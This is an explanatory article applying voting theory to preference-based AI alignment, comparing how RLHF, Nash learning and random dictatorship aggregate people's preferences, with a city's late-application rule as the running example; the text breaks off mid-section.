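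Among the five people, blue beats both other colours and red beats only green, so blue now wins. A step that looks like routine data cleaning has changed the voting rule and the result. The step also discards the size of each majority, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1.

With majority labels there is often no best set of finite scores. In the city's case the labels fit the order B, C, A perfectly, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gaps between scores. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite and leaves the order the same.

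### Near-duplicate responses

Elections usually have a fixed set of options. In RLHF, a language model generates the candidate responses and can word the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions can affect a Borda count.

Suppose the five people compare six candidates: red, green and four wordings of blue, and they have no real preference among the blue wordings. Red now gets 2 votes against each blue wording and 5 against green, for a total of 13. Each blue wording gets 3 votes against red, 3 against green and an average of 2.5 against each of the other three wordings, for a total of 13.5. Blue has overtaken red because the model happened to produce more versions of it.

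A reward-learning method is robust to near-duplicates if adding a response almost identical to an existing one gives both almost the same score and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that achieves this. It represents all possible responses as points in a space, with similar responses close together. Each candidate response y gets a weight w(y), the share of the space closer to y than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates therefore split the weight that one of them would have alone. Training multiplies the loss from each comparison between responses y and z by w(y) × w(z) and adds a small penalty on large scores.

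If each colour has a third of the space, each blue wording has a weight of one twelfth, and red ranks first again. With this weighting, the result no longer depends on how many wordings the model produces, but the rule is still Borda, and the majority's favourite still loses.

The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change smoothly across the space, and it depends on how the developer measures similarity. A poor measure might place "we accept late applications with a reason" next to "we refuse late applications without a reason" because the sentences share most of their words. The method would then treat the two answers as near-copies, even though they differ in emphasis and possibly in consequences.

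### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda result assumes that each response has its own freely chosen score. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes every score from shared features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which each response is represented by a list of numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights.

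Borda satisfies unanimity, but Ge and colleagues prove that this simple reward model can violate it. Even when everyone prefers one response to another, the trained model may score the second one higher. The proof covers the standard loss and a wide range of others. It assumes that the developer knows everyone's complete ranking. It also assumes that each person's preferences follow some weighted sum of the same features, so the failure can't be due to individual preferences being too complicated for the model.

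In a numerical example of their construction, each response has two features. Sixty per cent of people judge a response by the sum of its features, and the other 40 per cent want the first feature to be as low as possible.

| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| Y | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

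X and Y also have near-copies, at (1.99, 1) and (0.99, 1). The two groups disagree about almost everything, but both prefer Z′ to Z. The weights that minimize the standard loss are about 0.26 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second, so Z′ gets a reward of about −0.002, below Z's reward of 0.

The disputed comparisons among X, Y and Z largely determine the weights, because their features differ so much that small changes in the weights greatly affect the loss. Z and Z′ have nearly identical features, so ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the loss. Ranking them correctly would require the second weight to be more than half the first, which would worsen the fit on the disputed pairs.

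Ge and colleagues show that using majority labels restores a different axiom, pairwise majority consistency, which means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum can produce that ranking, the reward model reproduces it. But this doesn't solve the problem. They also prove that any rule of this kind that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes violate unanimity, because those verdicts don't distinguish a bare majority from a unanimous one.

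There is a rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes, then fills each later place in the same way. The rule is manageable to compute, but it replaces the loss that developers use to train reward models, so it doesn't fit easily into existing training.

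Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, look for a solution that keeps the loss. They consider systems that judge responses by a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they treat each principle as a voter. This makes unanimity more relevant in practice, since three principles agree far more often than thousands of people do.

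A more flexible reward model does not guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with limits on its parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models. All these results show that failure is possible, but not how often it happens in deployed reward models.

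Changing the comparison data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training a reward that is a weighted sum of features satisfies unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. They also assume that at least two voters want different things and that the loss meets some mild conditions, which the standard loss satisfies. The guarantee covers every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared.

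This is because, by symmetry, each voter's loss on such data depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the voter's own when the overall size of the weights is fixed. If the model gets a unanimous preference wrong, tilting its weights towards that preference reduces the angle to every voter's weights and so lowers everyone's loss. The original weights therefore can't have been the best.

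Equal lengths are easy to arrange, because a developer can rescale each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Both conditions matter, since even coverage alone doesn't guarantee unanimity under the standard loss if the lengths vary. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this consistency is always desirable. With two groups of voters, it makes the model follow the larger group entirely, even if the split is 51% to 49% and a compromise might be better.

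### Maximal lotteries

A reward model places all responses on a single scale, which is awkward when majorities go round in a circle. Maximal lotteries work with the pairwise votes directly. Imagine a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option wins the residents' vote scores the margin of victory. The loser loses the same amount, which makes it a zero-sum game. These are the scores for the player who names the option on the left:

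| | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| B | +20 | 0 | +30 |
| C | +20 | −30 | 0 |

A player may also choose at random, using a lottery p over the options. If M(y, z) is the margin of y over z, a maximal lottery is one whose average score is never negative, whatever the opponent names:

Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every option z

John von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games guarantees that such a lottery always exists. In the city's case, a player who always names B never loses, and any other strategy loses on average to that player. The maximal lottery therefore gives B a probability of 100%, as it would any Condorcet winner. B would still get 100% if it had won both contests by only 51 to 49.

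Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the 35 residents who favour refusal don't want officials judging people's excuses. If the city won't refuse everyone, they would rather it accepted everyone, so they rank the options C, A, B. A now beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. No option is a Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie.

The margins are 50, 30 and 20. A maximal lottery has to break even against each option:

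- against A: 20 p(C) = 50 p(B)
- against B: 50 p(A) = 30 p(C)
- against C: 30 p(B) = 20 p(A)

The solution is 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for C. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the most because an opponent who always names A would beat B by a wide margin, so the lottery must pick C often enough to offset those losses.

| Residents' rankings | First choices (A, B, C) | Borda points (A, B, C) | Maximal lottery (A, B, C) |
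|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 25, 35 | 80, 125, 95 | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| With the cycle | 40, 25, 35 | 115, 90, 95 | 30%, 20%, 50% |

A distributionally pluralistic model would give the same answers in both cases, because the first choices are the same. Random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one resident drawn at random, would too. The maximal lottery changes from choosing one option with certainty to drawing at random among three, and neither result matches the first-choice shares.

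Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives the other options. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are. Even a slight majority preference between two versions of an answer can move all the probability from one to the other.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model to play this game. Instead of a reward model, it uses a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. One policy beats another if people would prefer its responses more than half the time. Training looks for the policy π with the best worst-case result against any other policy π′:

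max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

With one prompt, a finite set of responses and no other constraints, the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this still holds if some people are indifferent between two responses, as long as they pick each with equal probability. Since people may favour whichever response comes first, developers should randomise the order.

Nobody can write out the table of margins for every possible reply, so in practice the model plays against itself. It generates responses, the preference model compares them with responses from the model's current or earlier versions, and training makes the winning responses more likely. In the colour experiments, a method of this type produced a model that almost always answered blue, whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the method produced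 each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily.

Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as in RLHF. The trained policy then differs from the maximal lottery, and even a Condorcet winner gets less than 100% of the probability.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

None of the rules so far accounts for how much people care. Suppose the 40 residents who favour A have missed deadlines through illness and could lose their homes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. The other 60 care much less and value their first choice at 0.3, their second at 0.2 and their third at 0. With the original rankings, the average value is 0.40 for A, 0.185 for B and 0.155 for C. Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery all choose B, whose average value is less than half that of A.

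Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare that a rule achieves. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate it for RLHF and Nash learning. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person who values two responses at u and v chooses the first with probability σ(η(u − v)). The parameter η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. With η = 5, a person chooses the better response 99% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, and 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

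The bound for maximal lotteries has a short proof. For any two utilities,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(Lu − ℓv)

where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope between 0 and η. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any other lottery, including the one with the highest average welfare. Call the maximal lottery's welfare W and the highest welfare W\*. Averaging the inequality over people gives 0 ≤ η(LW − ℓW\*), and therefore

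W\*/W ≤ L/ℓ = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

For Borda, the proof uses the inequality twice, so the upper bound is the square of this.

| η | Maximal lottery | Borda, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With η = 5, then, a maximal lottery achieves at least 39% of the best possible average welfare. Borda's exact distortion is unknown, but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the distortion of a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues also prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee less distortion than maximal lotteries when there are many options. These are worst cases, and most populations will lose less.

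The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably because, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, choices that follow utility perfectly don't show how strong a preference is. If people sometimes pick the response they value less, and do so more often when the gap in value is small, the rate of such choices carries information about the gap.

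The table leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a limit on that movement, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy within the limit. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with η. In their example, almost all comparisons involve a response c that the model hardly ever produces. The limit prevents training from making c common, so the choice is between a and b, whose scores come almost entirely from their comparisons with c. A tiny minority loves b, just enough for b to do slightly better than a against c. RLHF then favours b, although nearly everyone would get more from a.

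This result made RLHF look much worse than Nash learning, but a later paper traces the problem to the mismatch in the example. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (again including Haghtalab), analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting policy's own responses, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate. With a mismatch, the distortion also grows with the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer who cares about average welfare may therefore gain as much from collecting comparisons of the model's own responses as from switching to Nash learning.

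### What a second comparison adds

Suppose half of the people asked choose response y and half choose z. Everyone may be indifferent and picking at random, or two equal groups may feel strongly in opposite directions. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

Gölz and colleagues use the same idea to prove their lower bound. Suppose η = 5 and 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special response and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly, so no rule can do better than guess which response is special, even though its average welfare is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the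 others.

Two comparisons from the same person can reveal the difference. If each person compares the special response with two of the others, and their choices are independent given what they value, about 31% choose the special response both times, because the minority almost always does. An ordinary response wins both of its comparisons only 25% of the time. Looking at each person's two choices together therefore shows that a small group cares a great deal, which the first choices alone don't show.

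Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. A developer could then pursue goals other than average welfare, such as avoiding answers that are very bad for some people. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also provide this information, and the time a person takes to decide may roughly indicate how strongly they feel.

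The extra data help only if the method links each person's answers to one another. RLHF and Nash learning pool all comparisons, so a second answer from the same person is just one more comparison in the pool. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound holds for both methods however many comparisons each person makes.

Even the best bound on average welfare guarantees nothing for any particular group. Brodkey and colleagues address this for chatbots that can tailor their answers using information about their users. Their method learns one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. With enough data, it gives each group the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole.

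The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method can give each group a different coffee, but a city that has to apply one rule to every late application can't use it to give each group of residents a different rule.

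## Using a matched model's sampled answer as the decision

If the city has already trained a model to match residents' first choices, it could skip the aggregation rules, ask the model once which late-application rule to adopt, and carry out the answer. The model answers A (accept all late applications) with probability 40%, B (accept those with a reason) with probability 25% and C (refuse all) with probability 35%. An official who drew one of the hundred ballots at random and adopted its first choice would choose each rule with the same probability as the model. This procedure is called random dictatorship, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the rule that gives each option a probability equal to its share of first choices. So once the city acts on the model's sampled answer, distribution matching becomes an aggregation rule, and residents can judge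 it by axioms like any other.

### What the equivalence requires

The model's answers have to represent people's first choices from a fixed list of options. A survey that asks residents which rule they expect the city to adopt also produces an opinion distribution, but the residents are predicting the outcome rather than voting for a rule.

The match must also be exact. If the model's answers are 0.10 from the residents' in total variation, an option's chance can be off by ten percentage points. Developers may also change the chances by adjusting the model's temperature for other reasons. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the three probabilities before rescaling them, which gives A 46%, B 18% and C 36%. At a temperature of zero the model always answers A, so the procedure becomes plurality voting.

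Finally, the first sample must be binding. An official who wants C and can quietly ask up to five times has an 88% chance of getting it at least once. Taking the most common answer from many samples doesn't work either, because with enough samples that answer is almost always A.

Even when all these conditions hold, the two procedures agree only until residents change their minds, because new ballots reflect the change at once and the model doesn't.

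### What the lottery gives residents

The table shows how many of the hundred residents get their first, second and last choice under each decision. The lottery figures are averages over the three possible draws.

| Decision | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Lottery | 34.5 | 27.5 | 38 |

For first choices, the lottery's average is 0.40 × 40 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.35 × 35 = 34.5. For last choices, it is 0.40 × 60 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.35 × 40 = 38.

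The lottery beats B on first choices, by 34.5 to 25, but adopting A outright does better still. The lottery's score is an average of the options' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. To give as many people as possible their favourite, one should therefore choose A. B is the best choice if the aim is to spare people their least favourite, because nobody ranks it last. The case for the lottery has to rest on something else, such as giving every resident an equal chance of deciding.

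Neither count measures how much people care. In the earlier example where 40 residents could lose their homes, the lottery's average value is 0.26, well below A's 0.40 but above the 0.185 for B, the compromise that Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery all choose. With some other values, the lottery does worse than B.

### Why nobody gains by misreporting

Plurality voting is not strategyproof, which would require that nobody could gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 40 votes. The 25 residents who favour B like A least, and if six of them vote for C instead, C beats A by 41 to 40, an outcome all 25 prefer.

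Under random dictatorship, the same switch only hurts the people who make it. A resident's ballot matters only if the official draws it, in which case the city adopts that ballot's first choice. A resident who prefers B but writes C gives C the 1% chance that would have gone to B. Coordination doesn't help much either. Kim and colleagues point out that even if everyone who shares a favourite changes their ballots together, they can't raise that favourite's probability above their share of the population.

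In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that few other rules are strategyproof. The theorem covers rules for picking exactly one option from a fixed, finite list. Each person ranks all the options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability. People are assumed to compare lotteries by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Every strategyproof rule is then a random mixture of schemes in which a single person's ballot determines the result and schemes in which the result always comes from a fixed pair of options.

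For example, the city could draw two of the three options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. B would win two of the three possible contests and C the third, so the city would adopt B with probability two thirds and C with probability one third. On average only 13 residents would get their last choice, compared with 38 under random dictatorship. But if all hundred residents ranked the options A, B, C, the city would draw B and C a third of the time and adopt B, although everyone preferred A.

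A corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein excludes such cases. With at least three options, a strategyproof rule that gives no probability to any option that everyone ranks below another must be a mixture of dictatorships. Anonymity then requires that each person have the same chance of being the dictator, so the only rule left is the lottery that a perfectly matched model reproduces.

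*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) proves that a rule that limits chance in this way and satisfies a unanimity condition is still either manipulable or dictatorial. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen) notes that Gibbard's theorem also rules out any strategyproof lottery that always picks the Condorcet winner.

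Maximal lotteries do always pick the Condorcet winner, so people must sometimes be able to manipulate them. On honest ballots, the city's maximal lottery picks B with certainty. If the 35 residents who favour C move B from second place to last, they create the majority cycle described earlier, and the lottery becomes 30% A, 20% B and 50% C. If they value C at 1 and A at 0, they gain when they value B at less than 0.625. This takes coordination, but it also shows that one person can sometimes gain alone, because if the 35 change their ballots one at a time and end up better off, at least one of those changes must have been an improvement.

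Gibbard called mixtures like random dictatorship "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions, and a second corollary gives one reason. Suppose residents value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.6 and their last at 0. The lottery is then worth 0.55 to those who favour A, 0.50 to those who favour C and 0.46 to those who favour B, so all hundred residents would rather have B for certain. If a second choice were worth only 0.4, those who favour A or C would prefer the lottery, but their rankings would be the same. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, any strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would exchange for another must make one fixed person the dictator.

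The theorem also depends on strict rankings. If some residents are indifferent between A and B, the city needs a way to break their ties. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no tie-breaking method keeps the rule both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

### Random dictatorship over many queries

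An assistant answers many kinds of query, and nobody can rank all the policies it might follow. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts random dictatorship to a model that faces many queries, each a choice between two options. It describes each option by a list of features and assumes that the option's utility to a person is a weighted sum of those features.

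For query z, let α_z be the difference between the two options' features, and let θ_n be the weights of person n. A model with weights θ picks the first option with probability σ(α_z · θ). Compared with a coin flip, the model gives person n an average gain of

U_n = θ_n · ψ, where ψ = average over queries of α_z × (σ(α_z · θ) − ½)

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact. Everyone's gain depends on the same ψ, so two models with the same impact are equally good for each person, even if they answer particular queries differently.

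In this setting, random dictatorship draws a person and deploys the model that would decide every query as that person would. Drawing a new person for each query gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing one person for all queries. The rule is strategyproof because, on each query, a person's report can only move probability towards one option or the other, by an amount fixed in advance. An honest report moves it towards the option they prefer on every query, so no other report can do better. The rule is also unanimous, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, it deploys the model that is best by those preferences.

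Deciding each query by majority vote is also strategyproof and unanimous, so random dictatorship isn't the only such rule here. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes voters can have kinds of preference that weighted sums don't allow.

Running this lottery would require a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same impact as the lottery if the average of people's ideal impacts lies inside the set of impacts that models can achieve. If the average lies on the edge of that set, as it does when everyone agrees about every query, a single model can come as close to the lottery's impact as the developer likes.

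A model can match the lottery's impact without matching opinion. Suppose half the queries concern a small concession to applicants and half concern one twice as large, and leniency is the only feature. If 60% of people favour leniency and 40% oppose it, the lottery grants both kinds of concession 60% of the time. The single model with the same impact grants the small ones 56% of the time and the large ones 62%. Everyone's expected welfare is the same as under the lottery, but the model isn't distributionally pluralistic on either kind of query.

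The lottery can be very bad for total welfare because it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose one person in a hundred gains 150 units from the first of two options, while the other 99 gain one unit each from the second. The first option is better by 51 units in total, but the lottery picks the second 99% of the time, so it does worse on average than a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that whatever chances the designer gives people in advance, there are preferences for which the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare.

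The researchers used four data sets of choices between two options to see how much welfare the lottery loses with real preferences. People had chosen which patient should receive a kidney, who should receive donated food, which AI response was better, or which group to save in a trolley problem from the Moral Machine project. The AI-response data came from 2,387 annotators, and the researchers reduced each response to 15 features. In every data set, they estimated each person's weights from that person's choices.

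| Data set | Choices predicted correctly | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| AI responses | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The last column compares the lottery with the model that maximises total welfare, using a coin flip as the baseline for both. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80 to 20 split. The lottery lost less when more people agreed.

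If every query mattered equally and the majority's option always gave more welfare, the loss for AI responses would be 40% (1 − 0.60). The actual loss is only 26% because people agreed more on the queries where more was at stake. The worst case is the reverse, where a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

These losses are limited, but a quarter of the achievable welfare is still a lot to give up for strategyproofness. The estimates also depend on how well weighted sums describe people's preferences. For the Moral Machine, weighted sums predicted only 60% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where it barely changed the welfare results. The food data came from just 19 people.

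On AI responses, some annotators also did worse than under a coin flip, which the averages don't show. This happened whether the model followed the lottery, RLHF or total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, which removes such harms but lowers the average. However, this method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so they may gain by exaggerating how much they would lose.

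### When RLHF behaves like a random labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues also use their framework to analyse standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Let μ_z be the share of labels that favour the first option in query z. When the fit is as good as it can be,

average over queries of (σ(α_z · θ) − μ_z) × α_z = 0

The fitted model therefore has the same impact as drawing one of its labellers at random for each query and following that person's choice. This assumes that users ask the same mix of queries as in the training data, and that the model samples its answers from the fitted probabilities.

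If labellers always choose the option they prefer, and each labeller's share of the labels is the same for every query, the procedure is a random dictatorship in which each labeller's chance of deciding equals that share. Someone who labels twice as many comparisons as another person has twice the chance of deciding, whether or not the developer intended this.

People who sometimes choose the option they like less can gain by misreporting. For example, someone who slightly prefers one option and would honestly choose it 62% of the time can pull the model further towards it by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, such exaggeration always benefits the person doing it, although people whose honest choices are already consistent have less room to exaggerate.

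This account of RLHF is consistent with the earlier result that reward models rank responses by Borda count, because both follow from the same fitted scores. In the city's case, the fitted probabilities are slightly off for each pair of options but give each option the right average win rate. So on average, a model that follows them answers two-option queries as a randomly drawn resident would.

The developer can also use the scores to train a policy that chooses among all three answers. With strong optimisation, the policy gives the Borda winner, B, almost every time. So Wojtowicz and colleagues' result applies to a model that reproduces the fitted choice probabilities, while the Borda result applies to the order of the scores and the answer that strong optimisation selects.

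Weaker training spreads the answers more evenly, but it doesn't reproduce the first-choice shares either. Kim and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can always recover those shares. Suppose 50 residents rank the options A, B, C and 50 rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is tied, and random dictatorship gives A and C equal chances. If 50 instead rank them B, A, C and 50 rank them C, A, B, every pairwise vote is still tied, but random dictatorship gives B and C equal chances. A developer who wants to use random dictatorship has to ask people for their first choices.

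In practice, training usually produces a result between a lottery and the Borda winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a model that has only been pretrained to a random dictatorship in which people's influence depends on how much text they wrote. The comparison is loose, since people rarely write to state a first choice. RLHF then moves the model towards the Borda winner, but reaches it only if the penalty for leaving the starting policy is negligible. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a further problem, because the result depends partly on a starting policy that nobody designed to represent people's preferences.

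### Whether chance is acceptable for serious decisions

Many residents would object if the city settled a benefits rule by drawing lots, even if nobody could manipulate the draw. Legal scholars and philosophers have discussed this objection in work on lottery voting.

*Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) proposes that each electoral district draw one ballot and elect the candidate it names. A candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. The aim is to give seats to minorities that rarely win under current rules. Amar's precedent is the American jury. Local officials used to handpick jurors for their supposed wisdom, so too few jurors were poor, nonwhite, young, old or female. Many courts now draw candidates for jury service by lot.

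But Amar considers lottery voting workable only for choosing representatives, who then make the policy decisions. On this view, the city could use a lottery to choose members of a panel on late applications, but the panel would have to discuss the options and decide. Using a model's sampled answer as the rule leaves out that discussion and decision.

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that groups could also decide issues by lottery voting. He distinguishes three ideas that people often conflate. Democracy requires that decisions respond to what members of the group say they want. Political equality requires that members have equal influence, or an equal chance of it. Majority rule requires that the option with the most votes win. Lottery voting meets the first two requirements but not the third, so anyone who thinks majorities should decide needs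 a further argument.

Saunders's case is most persuasive when the same minority loses every vote. The minority's members can take part in each election and still never influence a decision, whereas a lottery gives them a real chance each time. He says that whether lottery voting is better will probably depend on circumstances such as whether a permanent minority exists. In the city's case, everyone ranks B first or second, so adopting it gives everyone at least their second choice. The argument would be stronger if there were only two options and the same 60 residents outvoted the same 40 every year.

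The seriousness of a decision doesn't by itself rule out using chance to make it. Philosophers have long debated whom a rescuer should save when only one of two groups can be reached in time. The rescuer could save the larger group, flip a coin, or hold a lottery weighted by group size, which would give five people a five-in-six chance against one person. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, acknowledges that the weighted lottery has perhaps had the least support of the three, but defends its fairness against objections by T. M. Scanlon and Iwao Hirose.

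This is a good reply to anyone who thinks lotteries suit only trivial matters, but it doesn't easily apply to the benefits rule. Unlike the rescuer, the city can choose a compromise. Some residents may also have much more at stake than others, whereas each person in danger has an equally strong claim to be saved.

A lottery also gives every option that anyone votes for a chance of winning, including cruel or illegal ones. Saunders accepts that a group may want to exclude some options because they are unjust rather than merely unpopular. The city could screen the list before the vote, but someone would have to decide what to exclude, just as when limiting a model to reasonable answers.

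Residents can watch an official draw a ballot, but they can't easily check that a language model's sampled answer was the first one drawn. A chatbot also normally draws a new answer for every user. If 1,000 people apply late without a reason and each asks the chatbot whether the city will accept the application, about 400 will get a yes and 600 a no, although their cases are the same. Anyone who gets a no can ask again and has another 40% chance of a yes. A single draw for the whole city also gives each applicant a 40% chance, but it treats all 1,000 alike.

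## Proportional shares or a majority winner, for one decision and for many

Drawing a ballot at random gives the 40 residents who favour A (accept all late applications) a 40% chance of getting it. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives them no chance, because B (accept those with a reason) wins both of its pairwise votes. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both give proportional shares and always pick the majority winner, and they propose a rule that lets a developer choose a compromise between the two.

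### Why the two aims conflict

The first of their two new axioms, population-proportional alignment, compares an option's probability π(y) with w(y), the share of people who rank it first. A rule satisfies the axiom at level α if

π(y) ≥ α × w(y) for every option y

Level 1 means exact proportionality. The level may differ between preference profiles but must always be above zero, so in its weakest form the axiom only requires that every option that is somebody's favourite gets some chance.

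Even this is incompatible with Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to give any Condorcet winner a probability of 100%. Two options are enough to show this. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A is the Condorcet winner, so B gets a probability of 0% even though 40% of people rank it first. The same happens with any split except a tie or unanimity.

Kim and colleagues also object that majority-based methods are unstable. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF with strong optimisation and Nash learning always give that answer. If a few people change their minds, the model always gives the other one.

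The second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what people with the same favourite can gain by misreporting their rankings. A group with share w of the population must not be able to raise its favourite's probability above γw + (1 − γ), for some fixed γ above zero. Only a group that makes up the whole population could therefore raise it to 100%. The Borda count violates this axiom. Suppose 30% of people rank three options X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, X, Z and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X wins, but if the 45% move X to last place, their favourite, Y, wins with certainty.

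### Estimating first choices from comparisons

Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but it needs people's first choices, which can't be determined from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose 5 of the city's residents ranked the options A > B > C, 35 ranked them B > A > C, 25 B > C > A and 35 C > A > B. Every pairwise vote count would stay the same, but the first choices for A, B and C would be 5, 60 and 35 instead of 40, 25 and 35.

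Comparisons do set upper limits. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each other option, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its worst pairwise result. The rule that Kim and colleagues propose calls this limit u(y) and gives each option a probability in proportion to it:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Upper limit from comparisons | 40% | 60% | 35% |
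| Probability under the rule | 30% | 44% | 26% |

The limits add up to 1.35. Since no option's first-choice share can exceed its limit, every option gets at least 1/1.35, or 74%, of its share. This minimum holds for both sets of rankings above, and a developer can calculate it without knowing which set is real.

With two options, the limits add up to 1 and the match is exact. With many options, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose there are M options and every pairwise vote is tied. One option may be the favourite of half the population and the last choice of the other half, but the pairwise data don't show which one. The safest policy gives each option a probability of 1/M, so that option gets only 2/M of its 1/2 share, or 10% with 20 options. Typical cases are better. In simulations with 1,000 people and 20 options, the average guarantee was 34%.

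On average, 28 residents get their last choice under the rule, compared with 38 under random dictatorship (the first-choice lottery) and none if the city adopts the compromise, B.

Residents can still manipulate the rule. If the 35 who favour C (refuse all) rank B last, C's probability rises from 26% to 35%, which is their share of the population. Under the maximal lottery, doing the same raised it from 0 to 50%. Kim and colleagues measure only the favourite's probability, but ranking B last also raises the probability of A, the option these residents like least, from 30% to 40%. If they value C at 1 and A at 0, they gain only if they value B at less than about 0.47.

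### Moving from shares to a single winner

A developer who wants more weight on majority opinion can use a variant with a parameter β, which is separate from the β in RLHF:

π(y) ∝ u(y) × exp(β × u(y))

Here is its effect on the city's decision. The last column shows the lowest ratio of an option's probability to its first-choice share.

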